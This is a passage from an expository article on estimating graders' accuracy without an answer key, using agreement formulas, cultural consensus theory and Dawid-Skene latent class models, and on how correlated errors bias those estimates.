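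But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A grader who spots every false calculation could still miss that a study addressed the wrong question. Using an expert's scores as the known answers avoids this problem but depends on the expert's judgment. *aipsy-judge* compares its AI grader with one psychologist, who helped design the scoring system and then scored 201 chatbot turns. The paper describes these scores as an expert reference with documented biases, "not ground truth".

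### Does the ratio need outside knowledge after all?

Weiss and Shanteau accept that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a high ratio, and they present a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. To address this, they say researchers must measure a behaviour that is central to the task, such as crossing time in the air traffic simulation, and that identifying this behaviour takes knowledge of the field.

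This answer works better for air traffic controllers than for graders. Researchers could time or count many aspects of a controller's work, so it matters which one they pick. But an organiser who asked Grader D to score the overall quality of each report had already picked the right variable. D's scores responded to something other than quality, and the organiser could have discovered this only by choosing or altering the reports.

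Both approaches need outside knowledge, but much less than a gold standard does. To test Grader D, the organiser needs to know only one fact about the task, that length alone shouldn't affect the score, whereas a gold standard needs a correct score for every report. Someone who can't judge a genetics paper can still be sure that its font doesn't affect its quality.

The problem is harder when people disagree about what is relevant, as the psychiatrists did about reminding users that they were talking to an AI. A pair of responses that differed only in this reminder would show which standard each psychiatrist used. It would not show which standard was right, so the organiser would have to decide that first.

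*Decloaking the privileged expert* (Weiss and Shanteau, 2012) uses "privileged experts" to mean professionals who owe their status to education or experience and whose judgments hardly anyone checks. Weiss and Shanteau propose replacing this privilege with temporary, task-specific certificates based on performance. But people would still have to decide what the certificates test, and if those people are privileged experts themselves, the tests may reward their own mistakes.

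## How can graders' error rates be estimated from their disagreements?

If several graders label the same items, an organiser can estimate each grader's error rate from their disagreements. The organiser doesn't have to guess which mistake to look for, as they would when altering reports to expose a mistaken standard. The calculation is easiest for three graders who each pass or fail the same reports.

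### Three graders and no answer key

Suppose every report is either sound or flawed, and each grader has a fixed accuracy, the share of reports they label correctly. The calculation assumes that errors are symmetric, so a grader is as likely to be wrong about a sound report as about a flawed one. It also assumes that errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among reports with the same true label, knowing that one grader was wrong doesn't help predict whether another was.

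With only two possible labels, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

This becomes simpler with a rescaled accuracy, u = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Replacing each p with (1 + u)/2 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = u₁ × u₂

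Suppose graders P, Q and R agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.74 | u(P) × u(Q) = 0.48 |
| P and R | 0.66 | u(P) × u(R) = 0.32 |
| Q and R | 0.62 | u(Q) × u(R) = 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that contain u(P) and dividing by the third leaves only P:

u(P)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So u(P) is 0.8, and P's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9. Then u(Q) is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and u(R) is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so Q's accuracy is 0.8 and R's is 0.7. The negative square root also fits the data, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The organiser can rule out this second solution only by assuming that the graders are mostly right.

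Treating the best grader's answers as the answer key would be simpler, but it would bias the error rates estimated for the other graders. Walter and Irwig note that researchers are sometimes tempted to make this mistake by assuming that a senior clinician is always right. If the organiser treated P as infallible, Q would appear to be 74% accurate instead of 80%, and R 66% instead of 70%, because they would be marked wrong whenever they were right and P was not.

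Disagreements between two graders aren't enough to estimate each grader's error rate. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 1 and 0.74, or about 0.85 for both.

The estimates also need many items. With 100 reports, an agreement rate can easily be five percentage points off by chance. If Q and R agreed on 57% of the reports instead of 62%, u(P)² would be 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.14, or about 1.10, and P's estimated accuracy would be an impossible 102%. The formula is sensitive to such errors because it divides by the product for the other two graders, which is small when they are weak.

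### Larger panels and cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about a culture they don't know well. They don't know the right answers, or which people know the most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a solution called cultural consensus theory. They assume that a person knows the answer to a question with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options, so

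accuracy = D + (1 − D) / L

With two options, D is the same as u, so a grader with an accuracy of 0.9 can be thought of as knowing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest. For any number of options, the agreement between two people gives

D₁ × D₂ = (L × agreement − 1) / (L − 1)

A larger group gives far more equations than unknowns. For example, 41 people form 820 pairs, each with its own equation, but have only 41 competences. Because of chance variation, no set of competences will satisfy all 820 equations exactly, so a computer looks for the set whose products come closest to the observed values.

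Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of medium difficulty. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the correct answers, and were slightly too high on average (0.54 compared with 0.49). They also picked two strong and two weak students to test the method on a very small group. The table also shows the result of applying the three-grader formula to the first three of these students.

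| | Formula for three students | Estimate from four students | Estimate from all 41 | Calculated from the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Strong student 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Strong student 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Weak student 2 | – | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Even three students were enough to separate the strong from the weak, but not to measure the strong ones precisely.

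Once the organiser knows each person's competence, they can work out the answers by giving more weight to competent people. This recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers using the responses of all 41 students, and 37 using only those of the four. The one mistake with the full group was to classify as true a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, which most of the students believed.

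The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone. If a group contained two camps with different standards, as the psychiatrists who rated AI responses did, giving each person a single competence score could not reproduce the pattern of agreement. Romney and colleagues check for this with factor analysis, which shows how many dimensions are needed to explain who agrees with whom. For the students, the first dimension was more than five times as large as the second, which is consistent with one shared key.

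Differences between the estimates may also be due to chance. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) notes that the method gives people different competence estimates even when they are all equally good, and provides a test for whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

### Ranking people by their agreement with others

If an organiser only wants to know who is better, an even simpler method is to rank people by how often their yes-or-no decisions match everyone else's, as Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) do in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*.

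To see why this works, compare two graders with the same colleague, who is right with probability p. If errors are independent, the expected difference between their rates of agreement with the colleague is

(p₁ − p₂) × (2p − 1)

If a colleague's accuracy p is above 0.5, the more accurate of two graders will agree with that colleague more often. The same is true of average agreement with many colleagues, so some of them can be worse than chance as long as the average accuracy of the whole group is above 0.5.

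P agrees with the other two graders 70% of the time on average, Q 68% and R 64%. These figures rank the graders correctly, but they are not accuracies. P is ten percentage points more accurate than Q but agrees with the other graders only two points more often. The gap shrinks more when the other graders are less accurate. If they are right 90% of the time, a ten-point difference in accuracy produces an eight-point difference in agreement, but if they are right only 55% of the time, it produces a one-point difference.

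Kurvers and colleagues tested the method on four sets of decisions with known correct answers. The last column of the table uses the same bell-curve assumption as the results for arithmetic and putting.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy | Pairs in which the person who agrees more is also more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 | 70% |
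| Detecting melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Forecasting political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Choosing the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 | 82% |

These strong results come from 330 people, compared with 32 in the two experiments that tested the CWS ratio against hidden answers. The researchers also chose people using one set of cases and measured their accuracy on another. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out people who did better than average on the new cases.

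The weaker result for radiologists may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. For the two medical tasks, they averaged the share of cancers detected and the share of healthy cases cleared. But only 27 of the 155 mammograms showed cancer, so agreement between radiologists depended mostly on how they judged healthy women. A radiologist who ordered more follow-up tests could find more cancers and still agree less with colleagues.

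The people with the best records tended to agree with one another, while those with poor records made different mistakes. But agreement did not identify the people who were right when most of the group was wrong, so it is unsuitable for choosing graders to catch errors that everybody else misses.

### A separate error rate for each kind of mistake

Agreement rates combine two kinds of mistake, passing a flawed report and failing a sound one. Some graders make one much more often than the other. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) analyse the judgments of five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of teeth. The fifth dentist reported decay in 789 teeth that the other four all called healthy. According to the fitted model, the first four were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better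 at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones.

The model is a latent class model that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed for patient records that contain errors. It has two sets of unknown numbers:

- The class frequencies, written π(k), are the shares of items whose true label is k.
- Each grader j has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the grader reports each label for each true label. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that grader j reports l when the truth is k.

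If the true label of an item were k, the probability of seeing all the graders' labels would be the product of one entry from each grader's matrix. Multiplying the entries is valid only if the graders' errors are conditionally independent. Since nobody knows the true label, the model adds up the possibilities:

probability of an item's labels = sum over k of [π(k) × θ₁(k, grader 1's label) × θ₂(k, grader 2's label) × …]

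Multiplying these probabilities over all the items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset. Fitting the model means finding the class frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

The same products show how likely each label is to be true. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example with two labels, where 20% of items truly belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two graders label an item 1 and a third labels it 2.

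| | Reported label | Probability of this report if the truth is 1 | Probability of this report if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Grader 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Grader 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three graders chose it. The probability is low because category 1 is rare, the first two graders often report it by mistake, and the third seldom misses it.

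A grader with a strong bias can still be useful, because the model allows for the bias. But if a grader reports category 1 for 90% of items whatever their true category, the probability of each label is the same for both true categories. These probabilities cancel out, so that grader's labels have no effect on the result.

In Dawid and Skene's original data, anaesthetists used written forms to rate, on a four-point scale, the health of 45 patients before surgery. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, they estimated that the first anaesthetist gave a rating of 1 to about 86% of the patients whose true category was 1, and a rating of 2 to about 10%. For 40 of the patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 100%. Some of the others were much less clear, including one with a 60% chance of being in category 2 and a 40% chance of being in category 1. These probabilities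 are reliable only if the model's assumptions hold, since they come from the ratings and not from a check on the patients.

### Estimating labels and error rates in turn

If the organiser knew the true labels, they could calculate the confusion matrices by counting. Given the matrices instead, they could use the products above to find the probability of each true label. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

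1. **Expectation step.** Use the current class frequencies and confusion matrices to calculate q(i, k), the probability that item i's true label is k. This is the calculation in Passonneau and Carpenter's example.
2. **Maximization step.** Treat those probabilities as fractional counts. The new π(k) is the average of q(i, k) over all items. The new θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of q(i, k) over the items that grader j labelled l, divided by the sum of q(i, k) over all the items that grader j labelled.

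Suppose three reports have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being flawed, and a grader failed the first and the third. The grader's estimated chance of failing a flawed report is (0.9 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1), or 0.625. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) studies a simpler version of the model with one accuracy per grader, which suits graders who are as likely to mislabel a flawed report as a sound one. Suppose P, Q and R grade 1,000 reports, half of them flawed, and the label counts exactly equal their expected values. All three graders then agree on 510 reports, P disagrees with the other two on 110, Q on 150 and R on 230.

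The algorithm first estimates the probability that a label is correct as the share of graders who chose it. If all three graders agree, their label gets a probability of 1, and if they split two to one, the majority's label gets 2/3. Grader P agreed with both other graders on 510 reports, with one of them on 380 and with neither on 110, so P's first estimated accuracy is (510 + 380 × 2/3 + 110 × 1/3) / 1,000, or 0.80. The algorithm then recalculates the probabilities, giving slightly more weight to P's votes.

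| Round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". It arrives at the same accuracies that the agreement formula gave directly. When P disagrees with both Q and R, the probability that Q and R are right is 51%, so P's vote counts for almost as much as theirs combined.

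Each round increases the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only better than others close to it. Organisers can run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If a grader's estimated accuracy reaches exactly 1, it stays there, because the algorithm treats all of that grader's labels as true and the next round gives an accuracy of 1 again. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate a small distance from 0 and 1 while the algorithm runs.

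Pullin and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version that reports a range of plausible values for each error rate. Their default starting assumption counts about as much as eight earlier ratings per true label, 60% of them correct. When they estimated only the best-fitting value of each error rate for the anaesthetists, the estimates were closer to 0 or 1 and therefore overconfident.

With many graders and many items, graders' accuracy can be estimated almost as precisely without an answer key as with one. Gao and Zhou proved that, under their model's assumptions, the standard deviation of the error in a grader's estimated accuracy approaches √[p(1 − p)/m], where p is the grader's accuracy and m is the number of items. This is the same as if the organiser had counted the grader's correct answers using a key. For a grader who is right 80% of the time on 400 items, it is 0.02. Estimates from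 a panel of three graders can't be expected to be this precise.

### When do the labels determine a single answer?

Estimating the error rates requires at least as many independent facts in the data as unknowns in the model. With pass-or-fail labels, the unknowns are each grader's two error rates and the share of flawed reports. The data are how often each combination of labels occurs. These frequencies add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others.

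| Graders | Unknown numbers | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three graders are therefore the minimum. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for three medical tests, which correspond to graders here, and warns that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Data from three graders usually show no sign of such a failure, because the model's seven unknowns can normally reproduce the seven frequencies exactly. A fourth grader leaves six frequencies for checking the model, although a good fit doesn't prove that its assumptions are true.

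All three graders must also provide some information. If R graded by tossing a coin, u(R) would be zero, and the formula for P's accuracy would become 0/0. The items must include both sound and flawed reports, since a set with no flawed reports can't show how graders treat them. The graders also need enough items in common, though they don't all have to label every item. The guide to the statistical software Stan describes the extension to incomplete data as relatively straightforward.

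The labels can be swapped even with plenty of data. Exchanging "sound" and "flawed" in the model and adjusting everyone's error rates to match doesn't change how well it fits. Four labels give 24 equivalent versions. Gao and Zhou choose the version in which the graders' average accuracy is above one half. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI graders, chooses the version that agrees better with majority votes.

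This choice always takes some outside knowledge. It's usually safe to assume that trained graders are right more often than wrong, but on trick questions most people may be wrong. A few reports with known labels would be better evidence.

Individual graders can be less accurate than chance. In a pass-or-fail task, someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who always gives the right one, because the model can reverse their labels. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the model cannot distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones if too many graders behave this way.

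### Allowing for difficult items

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a grader's chance of recognising a flawed report is the same for every flawed report. In practice, some flaws are obvious and others are subtle. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave every item its own difficulty in a 2009 model for labelling images:

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

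Ease is always positive, and difficulty is 1 divided by ease. A grader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but 62% of the time if the ease is 0.25. A grader with an ability of zero is right half the time on every item, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong label.

In a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, this model got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority voting. The researchers built differences in difficulty into the simulation, so it shows how much modelling difficulty can help when such differences exist. They also asked 20 people online to judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs were spontaneous or social. The model's labels matched those of two certified experts for 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting, a difference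 of ten photographs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from modelling difficulty rather than ability.

If one grader receives all the subtle cases, Dawid and Skene's model may make that grader look careless. A model that also estimates item difficulty can correct for this if the other graders have labelled enough of the same items.

### Using the content of the items

The models described so far don't use the content of the items. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) wanted to train software to recognise cancer in medical images. A biopsy would give the correct label, but it is expensive and invasive, so they relied on several radiologists' opinions.

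The researchers replaced the overall frequency of cancer with a software prediction for each image, based on features such as the size and shape of a suspicious area. In each round, the algorithm combines this prediction with the radiologists' labels to update the probability of cancer in each image. It then re-estimates each radiologist's error rates and retrains the software on the updated probabilities. If the radiologists are split, the image's features can help to decide between them. In the researchers' experiments, this worked better than majority voting or estimating all the labels before training the software.

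The method also shows how much weight each grader gets. A grader's sensitivity is the chance that they recognise a positive case, and their specificity is the chance that they recognise a negative one. On a logarithmic scale, a grader's weight is

weight = ln[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] + ln[specificity / (1 − specificity)]

This is 4.4 for a grader who is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, and 1.7 for one who is right 70% of the time.

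A grader who labels at random has a weight of zero. In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2012), Raykar and Yu turn this idea into a score for finding such graders:

score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The score is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a random one. If a grader's errors are symmetric, it equals u². Accuracy can rank graders differently when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of reports are flawed, and one grader passes everything while another correctly labels 80% of the sound reports and 80% of the flawed ones. The first is 95% accurate but scores 0, while the second is 80% accurate and scores 0.36. A grader who always gives the wrong label also scores 1, because the organiser can reverse their answers.

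### Scores with several levels

When graders use a five-point scale, each grader's confusion matrix has 20 independent entries, and few graders score enough items to estimate them all. Latent class signal detection theory reduces this number to five by assuming that the levels are in order. In this model, each grader has a noisy impression of an item's quality and compares it with four personal cut-offs, which describe how strict the grader is. The fifth parameter, discrimination, is the distance between the average impressions of neighbouring levels, relative to the noise.

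Suppose essays are either weak or strong, and a grader's impressions of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with the two averages 2 apart. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the grader classifies 84% of each kind correctly. If the grader becomes stricter and raises the cut-off by 0.5, they recognise 93% of weak essays but only 69% of strong ones, although their discrimination is unchanged.

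*Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2008) applied the model to written answers from tests run by ETS, an American testing organisation. The study also compared two designs, one in which every grader scores every answer and a balanced one in which only some of the graders score each answer. The balanced design is much cheaper for a large exam.

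The basic model assumes that a grader separates all neighbouring levels equally well, but some graders may easily tell a 1 from a 2 and struggle to tell a 4 from a 5. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) lets discrimination vary along the scale and provides tests for whether it does. This variation matters if an organiser mainly needs to pick the best of several good reports.

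As in the model Cao and Stokes used for wine judges, "discrimination" here is relative to the quality inferred from the whole panel.

### How the data requirements compare with those of the CWS ratio

| | CWS ratio | Error rates from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Graders needed | One | At least three |
| Judgments per grader for each item | At least two | One |
| Main requirement | Graders judge repeated items afresh | Graders make independent errors |
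| Assumption that graders are mostly right | Not needed | Needed to choose between swapped solutions |
| Result | How reliably a grader separates items | Each grader's error rates and the probable true labels |

For three graders and 20 items, the CWS ratio takes 120 judgments because each grader judges every item twice, while an analysis of agreement takes 60. Analysing agreement also avoids the need to disguise repeated items or wait for graders to forget them. It suits organisations that already send each item to several people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for groups of three or more AI graders that differ in reliability.

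One grader who labels everything three times can't replace a panel. Suppose Grader D, who rewards length, repeats 98% of pass-or-fail verdicts from one round to the next. If the organiser treated the three rounds as three independent graders, the formula would give an accuracy of 99%. In the anaesthetists' data, one anaesthetist rated every form three times, and the model treats the errors in those ratings as independent. This overstates the evidence if the anaesthetist held the same mistaken opinion about a patient each time.

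On a panel of graders who respond to quality, Grader D would agree with the others only about as often as chance predicts, or less, and so would get a low estimated accuracy despite a CWS ratio of 225. If most of the panel rewarded length, as D does, the graders who respond to quality would look inaccurate instead.

The two approaches may often favour the same people. In a study described by Romney and colleagues, the anthropologist James Boster asked members of the Aguaruna people to identify varieties of manioc growing in a garden. Those who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he tested them again. An organiser with enough resources could ask several graders to label all the items and to label some of them twice, which would help to separate guessing from differences in their standards.

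## When do estimates based on agreement go wrong?

The three-grader formula recovered the right accuracies because the graders' errors were conditionally independent. Suppose instead that Q and R learned from the same outdated textbook and both mislabel the same 138 of every 1,000 reports. On the other 862, their errors are independent, and Q is right 93% of the time and R 81%. Their overall accuracies are still about 80% for Q and 70% for R. P, who studied elsewhere, is right 90% of the time and makes errors independent of theirs.

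P agrees with each of the others as often as before, but Q and R now agree on 80% of reports instead of 62%.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| P and R | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Q and R | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The formula now gives

u(P)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256

So u(P) is 0.506, u(Q) is 0.48 / 0.506 = 0.949, and u(R) is 0.32 / 0.506 = 0.632. Converting these to accuracies ranks the best grader last.

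| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

### Why the best grader comes last

When two graders share errors, the correct equation has an extra term:

2 × agreement − 1 = u(Q) × u(R) + 4 × covariance of their errors

Q and R are both wrong about 15% of reports. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The covariance is the difference, 0.09, so the right-hand side is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. The three-grader formula leaves out the covariance term, so it overestimates the accuracy of Q and R, multiplying both their u values by √(0.60 / 0.24), or 1.58. P's agreement with them hasn't changed, so the estimate of u(P) shrinks by the same factor.

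A much smaller blind spot would also change the ranking. Q overtakes P once Q and R agree on more than 66% of reports, which requires a correlation of only 0.11 between their errors. R overtakes P when Q and R agree on 74%, which requires a correlation of 0.33.

The estimated labels also become less accurate. P disagrees with both other graders on 200 of every 1,000 reports and is right on 135 of them, but the fitted model gives P a 2% chance of being right each time. The model gives Q's vote more weight than P's and R's combined, so its labels are the same as Q's, which are 80% correct. A majority vote would get 83% right, and P alone 90%. Grading more reports wouldn't help, because the agreement rates would settle at the same values.

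### Two explanations for the same agreement

The organiser cannot tell from the three agreement rates that the estimates are wrong, because accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82 reproduce those rates exactly. Suppose the organiser adds a fourth grader, S, who is as accurate as P and whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's. P and S agree on 82% of reports. The formula gives P an accuracy of 0.90 when applied to P, Q and S, but 0.75 when applied to P, Q and R. This contradiction shows that some graders share errors, but not which ones.

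| Grader | Accuracy if Q and R share errors | Accuracy if P and S share errors |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Both columns reproduce all six agreement rates. To choose between them, the organiser has to know something else about the graders, such as who learned from which textbook.

Biostatisticians have the same difficulty with medical tests. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that estimated error rates can be biased when a model assumes the wrong kind of dependence between tests. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which assumption is wrong.

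One common model of dependence assumes that patients vary gradually in how easy they are to diagnose. Another assumes that some patients are so clearly ill or healthy that every test is right, and that the tests make independent errors on the rest. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier simulations in which these models gave substantially different error rates. The models were typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few panels of graders have more than ten members.

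### Checking the estimates against known answers

Researchers have sometimes compared a latent class model's estimates with a gold standard. Pepe and Janes (2005) did so in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* for three hearing tests given to 666 people. The table shows their results as error rates.

| Test | False alarms, model | False alarms, actual | Missed impairments, model | Missed impairments, actual |
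|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

The model made every test look much better than it was. It also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when 42% did. It gave anyone with at least two positive results at least a 78% chance of being impaired. But classifying those people as impaired would have given a false alarm for 42% of people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

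Pepe and Janes also derived formulas for three tests with separate rates for the two kinds of error. For test 1,

estimated sensitivity = share of positive results + √[C × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

C = cov(1,2) × cov(1,3) / cov(2,3)

where cov is the covariance between two tests' results and prevalence is the estimated share of people who have the condition. This has the same structure as the formula for P's accuracy. An uninformative test has a C of zero, so its estimated sensitivity is just its share of positive results. Any association between tests counts as evidence that they detect the condition, even if it comes from shared errors. In the hearing data, the tests shared errors among people with normal hearing as well as among those with impaired hearing.

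The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence partly with biological knowledge of how the test results arise. The equivalent for graders is knowledge of how they were trained and what they look at.

In a second comparison, described in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008), Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. They asked whether the graduates had ever received a D or an F, whether they had ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade, and what their worst grade was. The researchers then checked the university's records.

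The model estimated that the three questions missed 2%, 45% and 1% of the graduates who had received a D or an F, but the records showed that they missed 26%, 59% and 25%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or wants to hide it, will probably deny it however the question is asked. The model can't distinguish a person who consistently denies a bad grade from one who never had one. Its estimates for false alarms, where people reported a bad grade they hadn't received, were close to the truth.

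### When does the model overstate accuracy?

Spencer extends a result that John Uebersax published in 1988. It distinguishes the true class of an item from the class that the model constructs to explain the labels. Suppose graders respond to whether a report looks flawed, and the model's two classes are therefore "looks sound" and "looks flawed". If m is the share of truly sound reports that look flawed, then

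true false-alarm rate = (1 − m) × model's false-alarm rate + m × model's detection rate

If a grader fails 5% of the reports that look sound and 95% of those that look flawed, and 10% of sound reports look flawed (m = 10%), the true false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, but the model's estimate is 5%. The same argument applies to missed flaws.

The result requires two conditions. First, a grader must be more likely to fail reports in the model's "flawed" class than those in its "sound" class. An organiser can check this from the data. Second, once the model's class is known, the true class must not help to predict the grader's label. P violates the second condition because P often detects the truth when Q and R both miss it, so P's estimated accuracy was too low and the estimates for Q and R were too high.

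### Why a good fit is weak evidence

With four or more graders, the organiser can test whether the model reproduces how often each combination of labels occurs. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (2016), Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues evaluated such tests on simulated data based on three real examples. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, the tests lacked the power to detect violations of independence large enough to matter.

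Standard tests of fit can also wrongly suggest that a model fits badly when many combinations of results are rare. Koukounari and colleagues reanalysed data from 258 Ugandan children who had taken five positive-or-negative tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Only 17 of the 32 possible combinations of results appeared, and a standard test suggested that the model fitted badly. They then used a parametric bootstrap, which generates many datasets from the fitted model and checks how often they fit as badly as the real one. About 12% did, so the apparent misfit could easily have been due to chance. Van Smeden and colleagues also found that this method improves the evaluation of sparse data.

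Some violations of a model's assumptions don't affect how well it fits the data. Suppose 20% of patients have an infection, 20% have recovered from it and 60% never had it. Because antibodies remain after recovery, two antibody tests are each positive for 90% of the first two groups and 5% of the third. A DNA test is positive for 80% of current infections and 2% of everyone else. A model with two classes can reproduce these data perfectly, but its "infected" class then includes everyone who has ever been infected.

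| | Truth | Two-class model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients infected | 20% | 40% |
| False alarms from each antibody test | 26% | 5% |
| Infections that the DNA test detects | 80% | 41% |

The DNA test is the best guide to current infection, but the model makes it appear to miss most cases. Adding more antibody tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

In *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) studied how extra classes affect the estimates, using a Tanzanian evaluation of rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. They call this violation of the model's assumptions minor because routine tests of fit can't detect it, but say it causes major bias. Albert (2021) replied in the same issue with *Continued controversy in using latent class models for estimating diagnostic accuracy*.

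### A lone expert among novices

An expert grader who sees something the rest of the panel can't is in the same position as the DNA test. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports, 300 are sound, 500 have obvious flaws and 200 have a subtle statistical flaw that only the expert recognises. The expert labels every report correctly. Five novices judge by appearance, and each makes independent slips on 10% of reports. Each novice is right on 74% of reports on average, because novices usually pass the 200 with the subtle flaw.

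The model's "sound" class will consist of the 500 reports that look sound. It will estimate that each novice is 90% accurate, and that the expert is 80% accurate and fails 40% of sound reports. Adding more novices would only reduce the uncertainty in these estimates.

A grader who failed 40% of the sound-looking reports at random would produce the same pattern of labels as the expert. Having each grade the reports again can distinguish them, because the expert would fail the same 200 reports while the random grader would repeat only about 80 of those failures. A second expert would also help, since two experts would fail the same 200 reports but two random graders would both fail only about 80.

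Neither check shows that the 200 reports are flawed, but the expert can point to the statistical flaw, and someone else can verify it.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

A latent class model assigns one true label to every item. Spencer gives the example of a defendant who committed the crime but faces weak evidence. The correct verdict is guilty on the facts but not guilty under the legal standard of proof.

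Suppose five people judge 100 such trials, three by the legal standard and two by the facts, and nobody makes a mistake. The two standards give different answers in 20 of the trials. The model will estimate that the first three people are 100% accurate and the other two 80%. If one of the three judged by the facts instead, the scores for the two standards would reverse, even though still nobody had made a mistake.

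Pepe and Janes mention a related criticism of the method, that it isn't clear what an estimate of a test's accuracy for a disease means if nobody has defined the disease. The organiser can partly avoid this problem by asking narrower questions, such as "Did the defendant do it?" and "Does the evidence prove it?" Each of these has one answer, even if "What is the right verdict?" doesn't.

### Too few graders or too few items

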